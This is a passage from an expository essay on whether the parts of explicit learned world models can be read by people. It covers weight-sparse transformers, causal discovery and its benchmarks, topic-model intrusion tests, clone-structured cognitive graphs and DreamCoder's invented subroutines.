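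Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, come closer to a common reader test. They remove one non-zero weight from a network and record where the network's predictions change. A language model examines those places and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. The researchers then restore the weight only where a function predicts it matters, and separately only where the function predicts it doesn't.

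Suppose removing a weight raises the network's error by 0.010. Restoring the weight only where the function applies cuts that increase to 0.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only everywhere else cuts the increase to 0.009, which recovers 10%. The function passes because the researchers require at least 75% in the first case and allow at most 25% in the second. They also reject functions that apply to more than half of the text, since "always" would otherwise count as a good description of every weight.

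The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed, first on the text the language model had seen, then on new text, and finally on a stricter test using ten new samples.

| Network | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
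| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse networks do much better than dense ones, and the gap grows as the test gets stricter. Checking descriptions only against the text that inspired them would have made the dense networks seem far more interpretable than they are. But even in the best network, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test, and a description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. The two networks trained on stories share an architecture, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not try to match their performance.

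Researchers could adapt this test to explicit models by removing one of AXIOM's clusters or one of PoE-World's rules, having the same language model describe when that part matters, and checking the description on new games. Repeating the test on a neural network with the same score would directly measure how much the explicit form helps. Researchers would still need human readers to find out whether a person could use the descriptions to predict what either system would do next.

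## Whether the arrows in a learned causal graph can be believed

A person could use a causal graph to predict what a system that plans with it will do, even if the graph is wrong about the world. Suppose a robot's graph has an arrow from wet pavement to rain. An overseer who reads the graph can predict that the robot will hose the pavement if its goal is rain, but can't use the graph to tell what the hosing will achieve. Predicting the consequences of a plan requires correct arrows, and so does Ruthenis's standalone world model, which people would consult to learn about the world. Experts can draw the arrows from what they already know, but a machine has to find them in data, and the same data often fit several graphs equally well.

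### Three graphs that fit the same records

One part of the pavement network is a chain in which rain causes wetness and wetness causes slipperiness. With the earlier numbers, it rains 40% of the time, the pavement is wet in 92% of those cases, and a wet pavement is slippery 70% of the time. With suitable probability tables, a graph with both arrows reversed, or one in which wetness causes both rain and slipperiness, gives the same probability to every combination of the three variables. The three graphs differ only in what they imply would happen if someone wet the pavement with a hose.

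| Graph | Chance of rain, wet and slippery together | Chance of rain after hosing | Chance of slippery after hosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain → wet → slippery | 0.4 × 0.92 × 0.7 = 0.258 | 40% | 70% |
| slippery → wet → rain | 0.4264 × 0.8931 × 0.6765 = 0.258 | 68% | 43% |
| rain ← wet → slippery | 0.544 × 0.6765 × 0.7 = 0.258 | 68% | 70% |

All three graphs imply the same single independence: once we know whether the pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent, because any distribution that fits one of them also fits the others. Even a million records of rainy and dry days would therefore not let us tell them apart, but we could do so by wetting the pavement with a hose for a few days.

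Two causes that share an effect leave a different pattern, which an algorithm can recognize. If we ignore the seasons, rain and the sprinkler are independent until we learn that the pavement is wet. After that, learning that one occurred makes the other less likely. From this pattern, the algorithm can point both arrows at the pavement. In the full five-variable network, it can also work out that wetness causes slipperiness, because the reverse arrow would give wetness a third cause and change the independences. But the records don't determine the direction of the two arrows from the season, so they are consistent with rain causing the season.

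When the data don't determine which way a link points, a careful algorithm leaves off the arrowhead. An algorithm that must give every link a direction has to guess, and a reader can't tell its guesses from the arrows that the data support.

How much this matters depends on the true graph. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) reports a simulation of a chain of 50 variables, which has 50 equivalent graphs because any variable could be the origin. The test algorithm could find which variables were linked but chose the directions of the links at random. In randomly generated graphs, the sets of equivalent graphs were small, and the same algorithm did well.

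### How an algorithm looks for the graph

Three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, so trying every graph soon becomes impractical as variables are added. One family of methods instead starts with a link between every pair of variables and uses independence tests to remove links. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or given some of the others. It then looks for the pattern of independence that a shared effect produces, to direct the remaining links.

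A second family of methods scores each graph, rewarding a good fit to the data and penalizing extra arrows, and then changes the graph step by step to improve the score. According to *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018), searches guaranteed to find the best score could handle a few dozen variables, while approximate searches could handle thousands.

Zheng and colleagues introduced a third approach, NOTEARS, which lets every possible arrow have an adjustable strength. This resembles a step in Millidge's derivation, but NOTEARS still aims for a sparse graph. It solves:

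minimize (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in W)

subject to trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

*X* holds *n* records of *d* variables, and *W* holds the arrow strengths. The first term measures how badly each variable's causes predict it, and the second favours fewer arrows. W∘W squares each strength, and the expression in the constraint adds up the strength of all the loops in the graph. It is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. For two variables joined by an arrow of strength 1 in each direction, the expression equals about 1.09. Weakening one arrow to 0.1 reduces it to 0.01, and removing that arrow reduces it to 0. Because the value changes smoothly, a standard optimizer can push it towards zero. Finally, NOTEARS deletes all arrows below a chosen strength.

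### What the algorithm has to assume

Most of these methods assume that the data include every common cause of the variables. If nobody recorded the season, rain and the sprinkler would still be correlated, and an algorithm would link them directly. A reader might then conclude that switching off the sprinkler makes rain more likely.

The independence tests also assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only if the graph requires it. An example from Kugler and colleagues shows how this can fail. In medical terms, suppose that:

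dose = severity + chance

symptoms = 2 × severity − dose + chance

Suppose each extra unit of a medicine removes one unit of symptoms, but sicker patients receive more of it. If severity and the random part of the dose vary equally, the two effects cancel and the dose is uncorrelated with the symptoms. If all the variation also follows a bell curve, dose and symptoms are independent, and the algorithm deletes the arrow from medicine to symptoms. Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence if the strengths of the effects were random. It is more plausible in systems with a regulator, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at a steady temperature however much the heating runs.

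Nobody can test faithfulness from the data alone. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers choose between such untestable assumptions largely by convention. Some assumptions determine more of the arrows than others. For example, if all effects are linear, the random variation does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes, an algorithm can in principle recover the whole graph. Timing also helps, because AXIOM and similar agents predict the next moment from the present one, and an effect can't precede its cause. But timing does not rule out a hidden cause that affects one variable now and another later.

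### A benchmark that gave away the answer

Since researchers rarely know the true graph behind real data, they usually test their algorithms on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that common simulations accidentally reveal the causal order. Each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds some of its own. In a chain with arrows of strength 1.5 and one unit of new variance at each step, the variances are 1, then 3.25, then about 8.3, so sorting the variables by variance puts them in causal order.

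To show how much the variances reveal about the graph, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance, then uses ordinary regression to choose each variable's causes from those earlier in the order. It matched NOTEARS on the usual simulations. They then rescaled every variable to have the same variance, which is like changing the units of measurement. After this change, NOTEARS recovered neither the true graph nor the set of graphs equivalent to it.

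They also measured how often variance increases along a path from cause to effect. Chance would give 0.5. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations but 0.57 in real data on proteins in cells. The success of NOTEARS in simulations is therefore little evidence that its arrows would be right elsewhere. Rescaling the variables does not entirely remove the problem, because the correlation between neighbouring variables also tends to grow along a chain.

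### Graphs learned from real cells

Cells offer a harder test because biologists can intervene on thousands of them. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two public datasets of about 163,000 human cells each. In most of the cells, experimenters had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to suppress one gene. They targeted 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other. The algorithms had to work out which genes regulate which.

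The true graph is unknown, so Chevalley and colleagues checked the arrows against cells they had held back. Suppressing gene A should change the activity of gene B if the graph has an arrow from A to B, but not if it has no path from A to B. This test can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other genes. They also compared the graphs with biological databases.

Most of the methods could not process all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller groups and combined the results. A gene in one group can then be a hidden common cause of genes in another. The methods that used the interventions did no better overall than those that used only undisturbed cells, although in theory interventions should have narrowed down the possible graphs. One algorithm that adds and removes arrows to improve a score did no better on either dataset than its version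 that doesn't use interventions. Another method did improve in one cell line when given more interventions. Cells also contain feedback loops, which most of these algorithms can't represent.

Newer methods can recover small simulated networks but still disagree about real ones. In Sprengel and Velten's (2026) *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, the best two methods scored about 0.9, where 1 is perfect, on simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise. Sprengel and Velten then ran a similar set of methods on real melanoma cells. With all 221 usable genes, no two methods' graphs had more than 4.8% of their combined arrows in common. On 40 genes chosen for their good data, the highest overlap was 28%, between two versions of the same method. When graphs disagree this much, at most one of them can be mostly right,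 yet all of them would be equally easy to read, with every node labeled with the correct gene.

On the real cells, the highest-scoring method only measures how much each gene's average activity changes when another gene is suppressed. Most of the scores are based on the same kind of change, which favours this method. It also did best on a separate check against known groups of genes, although all the methods scored low. However, it draws an arrow from gene A to gene C even when A affects C only through gene B, so its graph would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when B is blocked.

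Researchers now also train neural networks on large collections of simulated systems to output a causal graph directly. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with older methods on 1,200 simulated systems and some real datasets with published graphs. The rankings changed greatly from one kind of system to another, and methods that did well on standard simulations did not reliably do well on real data. Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained network may score well only because the test resembles its training data.

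### Variables that arrive without names

In all these experiments, a person had already chosen and named the variables. A machine that learns from camera images has to find the variables as well as the arrows. Researchers call this causal representation learning, and their theorems specify what a perfect learner could recover. In the best case, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines it, each learned variable *Z* corresponds to one true variable *Z\**:

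Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z\*π(j))

Here π reorders the variables and ψ is any reversible change of scale. If the true variables are the brightness of a red lamp and a blue lamp, a perfect learner might return the cube of the blue brightness first and a negative multiple of the red brightness second. In a weaker case, the learner recovers only groups of variables and may mix the variables within each group.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner can recover the variables and their graph up to order and scale. It adds that nothing better is possible without further information about the variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) explains that the scale stays arbitrary because the part of the model that turns variables into images can undo any change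 to them.

These theorems make Wentworth's point about random strings precise. Even with unlimited data and perfect learning, the result is a graph of unnamed nodes. But each node would stand for exactly one real cause, so a person would not have to separate several causes within one node.

The conditions are demanding, though. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that the data must include at least one intervention on every hidden variable. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) allows almost any smooth relationship between variables and images, but its guarantee uses two interventions on each variable. A system that hasn't yet identified the variables can't easily arrange these interventions itself.

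*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested the theory on a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Five settings determine each picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of two polarizing filters. The researchers chose the settings according to a known causal graph, intervened on each one and collected 60,000 images. They then used a method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations* to try to recover the five settings and the graph from the images.

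| Images | How well the learned variables match the settings (1 is perfect) | Average errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

On the real images, five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs. A simple network trained with the correct answers could recover all five settings, so the images did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to noise, such as the flickering of the light, which the method assumes is absent. Two other kinds of method also failed to recover the settings consistently. The device is far simpler than a street or a kitchen, so these methods would probably fail there too. A better method might still succeed, since the theorems do not rule it out.

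### Whether a correct diagram helps its reader

Even a correct, well-labelled graph is useful only if people can reason with it. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested this with everyday questions. In one experiment, 1,718 people advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. The right answer was to maintain a healthy diet. Some received no further information, some read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and others saw the same causes in a small diagram.

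Without help, 88.8% of people answered correctly, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. People who saw the diagram were more likely to choose a half-hour walk every weekend, which has some connection with weight but is a poor plan.

A question about managing type 2 diabetes gave the opposite result for people without the disease. They answered correctly 69.9% of the time without a diagram and 86.6% with one. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50% among people with the disease, but there were only 23 of them, so this difference may be due to chance. Repeating both experiments confirmed the effects for weight and for people without diabetes. The diagram also made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes.

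Zheng, Marsh and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine a new diagram with what they already believe. A further experiment indicated that feeling familiar with a subject may matter more than knowing about it. *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as still unknown. Earlier research mostly missed the problem because, as *Less is more* points out, it used small causal structures about unfamiliar things.

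These experiments asked people to give advice, whereas an auditor would use a diagram to work out what a machine has learned. That may be easier, because the auditor doesn't have to agree with the diagram. But the auditors of a medical AI would probably be doctors, who have strong beliefs about the subject and might see the arrows they expect instead of the ones drawn. The diagrams in the study also had only a handful of nodes, so the results are weak evidence about graphs with thousands.

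### Testing the arrows with new interventions

In a direct test, a machine would learn both the variables and the arrows from raw data. Researchers would then freeze the graph and intervene on parts of the system that nobody had manipulated during training. They would compare the graph's predictions with those of a neural network trained on the same data, to see whether the graph adds anything. Outside readers would also predict the outcomes, one group with the graph and another without it.

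Chevalley and colleagues say that a complete set of such experiments in cells would cost too much. In a light tunnel or a video game, each intervention costs almost nothing, and researchers know the true causes. An agent whose arrows are right there could still be wrong in the wider world, but if its arrows are wrong even there, an overseer has no reason to trust them elsewhere. For the readers' part of the test, somebody must first work out what each variable represents, because readers can't otherwise predict what will happen to it.

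## Whether people can name the variables a model learns

Topic models are a good test of whether people can name the variables a model learns. A topic model is an explicit generative model of text whose latent variables, called topics, are left unnamed by training. Wentworth argued about labels from first principles, but researchers have been testing people on topics since 2009.

### Topics as lists of words

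The most influential topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. To generate a word, LDA picks a topic according to the document's proportions, then picks a word from that topic. Adding up over the topics gives:

P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | document)

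A person chooses the number of topics, and the learning code finds both sets of probabilities from the documents. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, show three topics from a model with 50, trained on articles from the *New York Times*:

| Topic | Most probable words |
|---|---|
| 1 | computer, technology, system, service, site, phone, internet, machine |
| 2 | play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director, stage |
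| 3 | sell, sale, store, product, business, advertising, market, consumer |

Most readers would probably call these technology, film and theatre, and business. In an invented example, an article about buying films online is 50% topic 1, 40% topic 2 and 10% topic 3. The word "movie" has a probability of 0.001 in topic 1, 0.03 in topic 2 and 0 in topic 3, so its probability in this article is 0.0005 + 0.012 = 0.0125. When the word appears, it has a 96% chance of having come from topic 2.

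Chang and colleagues' largest model had 150 topics and a vocabulary of 15,273 words, which makes about 2.3 million probabilities. Only the 150 topics need names, because each probability is attached to a word that people already understand. Counting parameters, as Byrnes does, would greatly overstate the work of labelling such a model.

### Spotting the intruder

Chang and colleagues devised two tests. In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and tries to pick the intruder. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic makes no sense to people, they have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

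In topic intrusion, a person sees the title and opening sentences of a document along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and the person has to find the fourth, to which the model assigns a low probability. Like word intrusion, the task tests whether a topic means anything to people, but it also tests whether the topic turns up in the documents where they would expect it.

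The researchers trained LDA and two other topic models on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight paid online workers judged each item. They reliably recognized that "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" belonged together. Seven of the eight rejected "taxis" from a list that also contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", although the model had put "taxis" there.

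The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the words that appeared in test articles ranked 852nd on average in its predictions, compared with 930th in LDA's. But its topics did worst with the human judges. Across the models, those that predicted better tended to score lower on word intrusion. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained.

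Part of the correlated model's poor result may come from the test. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one may fit quite well in the other. Topic intrusion also has a weakness in its scoring, which compares the share of the document that the model gives to the true intruder with the share it gives to the topic the judge picked:

score = average over judges of log(share of true intruder / share of topic picked)

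The best possible score is 0. If the model gives the intruder 1% and the judge's choice 40%, the score for that judge is −3.7. But a useless model that gives every topic the same share always scores 0, because the ratio is always 1. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) found this flaw using a model that spread its probability almost evenly.

People still found the word intruder roughly 80% of the time for LDA, so many of the variables an explicit model learns can make sense to people who didn't build it. The task was somewhat easier because the researchers had removed proper nouns, after early trials demanded too much general knowledge. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019), people found intruders more often in topics that users had helped to shape than in topics learned without guidance, even when other users had shaped them. This fits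 the claim that models are easier to read when people choose their parts, though here people only guided the choice.

### Replacing the judges with a formula

Human judges cost money, so researchers looked for a formula that would predict their answers. The usual choice measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large collection of text. For each pair of words *a* and *b*, it computes

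log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a, b) is the chance that both words appear in the same short stretch of text. The result is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. Two words that each appear in 1% of stretches and share 0.5% of them score 0.74. Averaging over the pairs gives the topic's coherence score.

This formula agreed reasonably well with people on older topic models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues found in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) that researchers then relied on such scores for newer models trained with neural networks. Of 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics, none had systematically tested those topics on people.

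Hoyle and colleagues ran the missing test on LDA and two neural topic models, with at least 15 judges per topic. They calculated that the eight judges in the 2009 study were too few to compare models reliably. One neural model scored clearly highest on the coherence formula. People did better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but they rated LDA's topics as more coherent. In simulated comparisons, between 31% and 48% of the differences that were significant under the formula did not appear in the human judgments. For a rival formula at its best setting, the figure was still 19%.

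Four topics from the *New York Times* show how the scores can diverge. Judges rated each topic from 1 to 3.

| Some of the topic's words | Coherence formula | Average rating | Judges who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, listed, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
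| city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The formula favours specialist jargon. Judges knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA but only 70% for the winning neural model. The neural model's results improved when the researchers dropped answers from people who didn't know the words. The second topic's words are familiar but seem unrelated until one learns that they come from property listings. Anyone who opened a few of the articles could name this topic at once, so a variable can have a name even when people can't work it out from the word list.

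### Letting a language model do the naming

A language model could read both the word list and the articles. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), work from 2025 already uses language models to find intruders and rate coherence. A language model that succeeds at these tasks can tell which words belong together, but it might still misname the topic. Given "bedroom, bath, taxes, broker", it could propose "home ownership", which fits the words reasonably well but would lead a reader to expect articles about mortgages and repairs.

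The coherence formula agreed with people's judgments on one kind of model but not on the next, so an automatic namer that does well on newspaper topics would need new human checks before anyone used it on a robot's world model. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* adds that researchers have rarely, if ever, run word-intrusion tests on specialist collections, partly because of the cost. This gap matters because a model of the whole world would contain many specialist variables.

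Workers in the 2009 study earned 7 to 15 cents for a job of ten items, so testing one ordinary topic on eight people cost about 6 to 12 cents. At that rate, testing a million variables would cost between $56,000 and $120,000. Fairer wages would raise the price. The estimate also applies only to variables that can be summed up in a few words, and a variable learned from images has no word list to show workers.

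### Hidden states that copy an observation

Topic models also don't predict what will happen after an action, so they are not world models. The clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) is a world model that George, Rikhye and colleagues developed at Vicarious to model the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation (*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, 2021).

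Different places can look the same. For example, an agent might experience the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. A model with a single state for C doesn't record how the agent got there, so it also gives probability to A, C, D. CSCG gives C several hidden states, called clones, which all produce the same observation. One clone can then follow A and lead to E, while another follows B and leads to D.

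Designers fix the number of clones and which observation each one produces. The system learns only the transitions between them. With *x* for observations, *a* for actions and *z* for clones, the probability of an experience is

P(x, a) = Σ P(z₁) × ∏ P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

where the sum covers every sequence of clones that could have produced the observations. Training alternates between two steps: estimating which clone was active at each moment, and using these estimates to update the transition probabilities.

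In one experiment, an agent wandered for 50,000 steps through a room with 48 places but only four distinct observations. It recorded its actions as numbers, with no information about which number meant "move north". CSCG recovered the layout of the room, with a few redundant nodes. It also learned a room of 6 by 8 places that looked the same everywhere except near the walls. In a similar room of 9 by 11 places, it failed to distinguish some of the central places.

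In the published drawing of the learned graph, each node has the colour of the observation it produces. Readers can see that the drawing resembles the room because a picture of the room is next to it. Without that picture, a reader could still use a node's colour and neighbours to describe it as "the red place two moves from the yellow corner". The graph's structure therefore provides some of the meaning that labels would otherwise supply. Describing nodes this way is easy in a flat grid of 48 places, but it would be much harder in a graph of a million states that cannot be drawn on a page.

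### What a clone stands for

Experimenters usually try to find out what a clone represents by recording the agent's true position whenever the clone is active. In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) call reading a clone as a location "an interpretive convenience for the experimenter". The agent never receives its coordinates and doesn't need them to plan a route. On their account, a clone represents the sequence of observations that led up to the present one.

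When a CSCG trained in a square room was tested in a wider one, some clones that had been active in one place became active in two. One place was at the original distance from the left wall, and the other was at the original distance from the right wall. These clones were more active at the left-hand place when the agent walked only to the right. Someone who had named such a clone "middle of the top edge" would not have predicted either result, but "a few steps along from a side wall" accounts for both.

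A clone can also stand for something other than a place. When the agent ran three laps of a track before each reward, CSCG learned different clones for different laps. When the reward came after four laps, the clones for the third lap were active on both the third and the fourth. The name "third lap" was accurate for these clones during training but wrong in the four-lap task.

Newer work with images still relies on the experimenter's knowledge. In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) assigned a handwritten digit to each place in four grid worlds and showed the agent a new picture of that digit at every visit. A neural network sorted the pictures into types, and a CSCG learned the map. The system never received the true positions, but the researchers used them afterwards to match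 each hidden state to the place where it was most often active. These matches were right for 95% to 98% of the steps in a test run.

This is strong evidence that the states correspond to real places, even in the largest world, with 87 places and 151 states. But the researchers supplied the list of places, and they had to filter the map. When they kept every link with a weight above 1%, only 16% of the links in the largest world joined places that were really adjacent, so a reader of the raw transition table would see mostly false connections. Counting only moves that made up more than 0.2% of the steps in the test run removed all the false links in that world.

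Experimenters also use their own knowledge to name more abstract variables. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) uses one CSCG to learn a maze and another to learn the task the agent performs in it. The researchers already knew the task's rule, and their drawing of the second graph marks in red the states the agent uses when following it.

### Naming variables blind

None of these experiments asked people who didn't already know the answer to name a world model's variables. Hoyle and colleagues, like earlier researchers, want to judge topic models by how well people can explore and label documents with them. The same idea would work for a CSCG. One group of readers who have never seen the environment would study each hidden state's connections and some recordings of when it was active, then write a short description of it. A second group would use only these descriptions to predict when each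 state becomes active in new recordings.

If a state is active 2% of the time, a reader who always answers "inactive" will be right 98% of the time, so the test should use equal numbers of active and inactive moments. The inactive moments should also show the same observation as the active ones. Otherwise "a red place" would be a good enough description of any clone that produces red, even though it doesn't tell those clones apart. Some recordings should come from changed environments, such as a wider room or a fourth lap, to catch names that only worked during training.

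Language models could describe the same states, and the second group's predictions would show whether those descriptions were as useful as the human ones. Researchers could then repeat the test on models with hundreds, thousands and millions of hidden states. If the predictions stayed accurate, Byrnes's worry about the number of unlabelled parts would be much weaker, since machines could do most of the naming. If the predictions got worse as models grew, making a learned model explicit would not be enough to keep it readable.

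## Whether people can read subroutines that a machine invents

In library learning, a program synthesis system invents reusable subroutines from the programs it has already found. PoE-World uses handwritten helpers such as `touches`. A system with library learning would invent its own, and readers would have to work out what they do. Even if a subroutine's name is just `f1`, its code defines it in terms of simpler functions, and anyone can run it on an example. A hidden state in a CSCG is harder to interpret because it has no definition, so readers can only study its connections and when it is active.

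### Three programs and the piece they share

Each of the three programs below, invented for illustration, takes a list of numbers `xs` and returns a shorter one. `fold` goes through the list from the last item to the first and builds a result, starting here from an empty list. `cons(x, rest)` puts `x` at the front of the result so far.

```
fold(xs, [], (x, rest) -> if(x > 2,  cons(x, rest), rest))
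fold(xs, [], (x, rest) -> if(x < 9,  cons(x, rest), rest))
fold(xs, [], (x, rest) -> if(x != 0, cons(x, rest), rest))
```

They differ only in the test applied to `x`. A library learner can therefore move everything else into a new function and turn the test into an input, `p`:

```
f1(xs, p) = fold(xs, [], (x, rest) -> if(p(x), cons(x, rest), rest))
```

The first program then shrinks to `f1(xs, x -> x > 2)`. If we ignore punctuation and the inputs listed before each arrow, the three original programs have 11 symbols each, or 33 in all. The definition of `f1` has 10 symbols and each shortened program has 5, for a total of 25. With only one program, `f1` would not be worth adding, because it would raise the total from 11 to 15.

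A reader can find out what `f1` does by trying it on the list [8, 1, 5] with the test `x > 2`. The 5 passes, so the result becomes [5]. The 1 fails and changes nothing. The 8 passes, which gives [8, 5]. The function evidently keeps the items that pass the test, which programmers already call `filter`.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder, the best-known library learner, repeats three steps (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021). First, it searches for short programs that solve a set of tasks, each specified by a few examples. It then adds functions to its library that make those programs shorter. Finally, it trains a neural network on solved tasks and on random programs built from the library, so that the network can suggest which functions a new task needs. The network guides the search but is not part of the programs it finds.

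The second step looks for the library *L* with the lowest total cost:

cost(L) = −log P(L) + Σ min [−log P(task | program) − log P(program | L)]

The first term grows with the size of the functions in the library. The sum runs over the solved tasks, and for each one DreamCoder rewrites the program with the library in the way that adds least to the sum. If a task has fixed right answers, −log P(task | program) is zero for any program that solves it. The last term measures the program's length, counting frequently used functions as shorter. The 2021 version also adds a fixed amount for each function. Without these refinements, the total is the size of the library plus the size of all the programs rewritten with it, as in the count of 25 symbols.

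Shared pieces are often harder to spot than in the example. One of DreamCoder's programs doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. As first written, the two had little code in common. DreamCoder represented about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways of writing each program in a compact graph, without listing them all. One rewriting exposed the shared function `map`, which applies any given operation to every item.

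### Unfolding a function that uses other functions

DreamCoder can build new functions from ones it has already invented. It learned `filter`, used it to find the largest number in a list, used that to find the *n*th largest, and finally sorted lists. The code below is an invented version of this chain, with `f1` as before:

```
f2(xs)    = first(f1(xs, x -> empty(f1(xs, y -> y > x))))
f3(xs, n) = f2(f1(xs, x -> length(f1(xs, y -> y > x)) >= n - 1))
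f4(xs)    = map(range(1, length(xs)), n -> f3(xs, n))
```

A reader who knows that `f1` filters can see that `f2` returns the largest number in the list, because it keeps each number with nothing greater and takes the first. `f3` finds the largest number that has at least *n* − 1 greater numbers. `f4` does this for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which turns [8, 1, 5] into [8, 5, 1].

A reader who starts at `f4` without any notes has to read through three other functions to reach familiar ones. Written out in full, `f4` contains six copies of `f1`, but the reader only has to understand `f1` once. In DreamCoder's own solution, sorting takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 calls without it. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the 32-call version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

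How many subroutines a reader needs to open depends on what they want to know. `f4` turns [5, 5, 3] into [5, 3, 3] because `f3` mishandles repeated numbers, but someone who tries it only on [8, 1, 5] might name it "sort". (The fault is in the invented code, not in DreamCoder's.) To find the fault, the reader has to open `f3` but not `f1`.

### What DreamCoder learned

In the longer 2020 version of the paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) applied DreamCoder to eight domains.

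| Domain | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218 | About 20 new functions, including `filter` |
| Text editing | 108 test problems | Solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after |
| Pen drawings | 160 images | Solved nearly 100% of held-out tasks |
| Block towers | 107 | Solved nearly 100% of held-out tasks |
| Text patterns | 256 | Learned formats such as dates and phone numbers |
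| Curves | Polynomials and ratios of them | Learned equations with few adjustable constants |
| Physics | 60 laws and identities | Learned 93% |
| Basic programming | 20 | Solved all 20 |

Other methods never solved more than 60% of the held-out drawings or towers. Across the domains, deeper libraries tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). Depth and success both grow during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. But the best libraries also tended to have the most layers for a reader to work through.

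In physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list functions such as `map` and `fold`. It invented vector sums, inner products and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. However, it received numerical data for the quantities in each law, such as mass and distance, so it only had to find the formulas relating them. The data also had vectors already written as lists and physical constants expressed in Planck units, which remove many constants from the equations.

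These starting functions also make the library readable. Even if an invented function builds on many layers of others, its definition ends in operations that people understand, as Ruthenis wants from a chain of definitions. The facts b0 and b2 in STRIPS-WM have no such definitions, because a neural network determines when they are true. Readers also recognize an inverse-square law because physicists named it long ago. If a function described a regularity that nobody had noticed before, readers would have its definition but no familiar idea to connect it with.

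Ellis and colleagues inspected the libraries themselves and called the functions interpretable. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which calls DreamCoder's libraries "not necessarily interpretable". It explains that deciphering them requires knowledge of both the domain and lambda calculus, the formal notation DreamCoder writes in.

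### Compressing larger collections of programs

DreamCoder's method of rewriting programs takes too much time and memory for large collections. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly. They illustrate it with three short programs that contain these expressions:

```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
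2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

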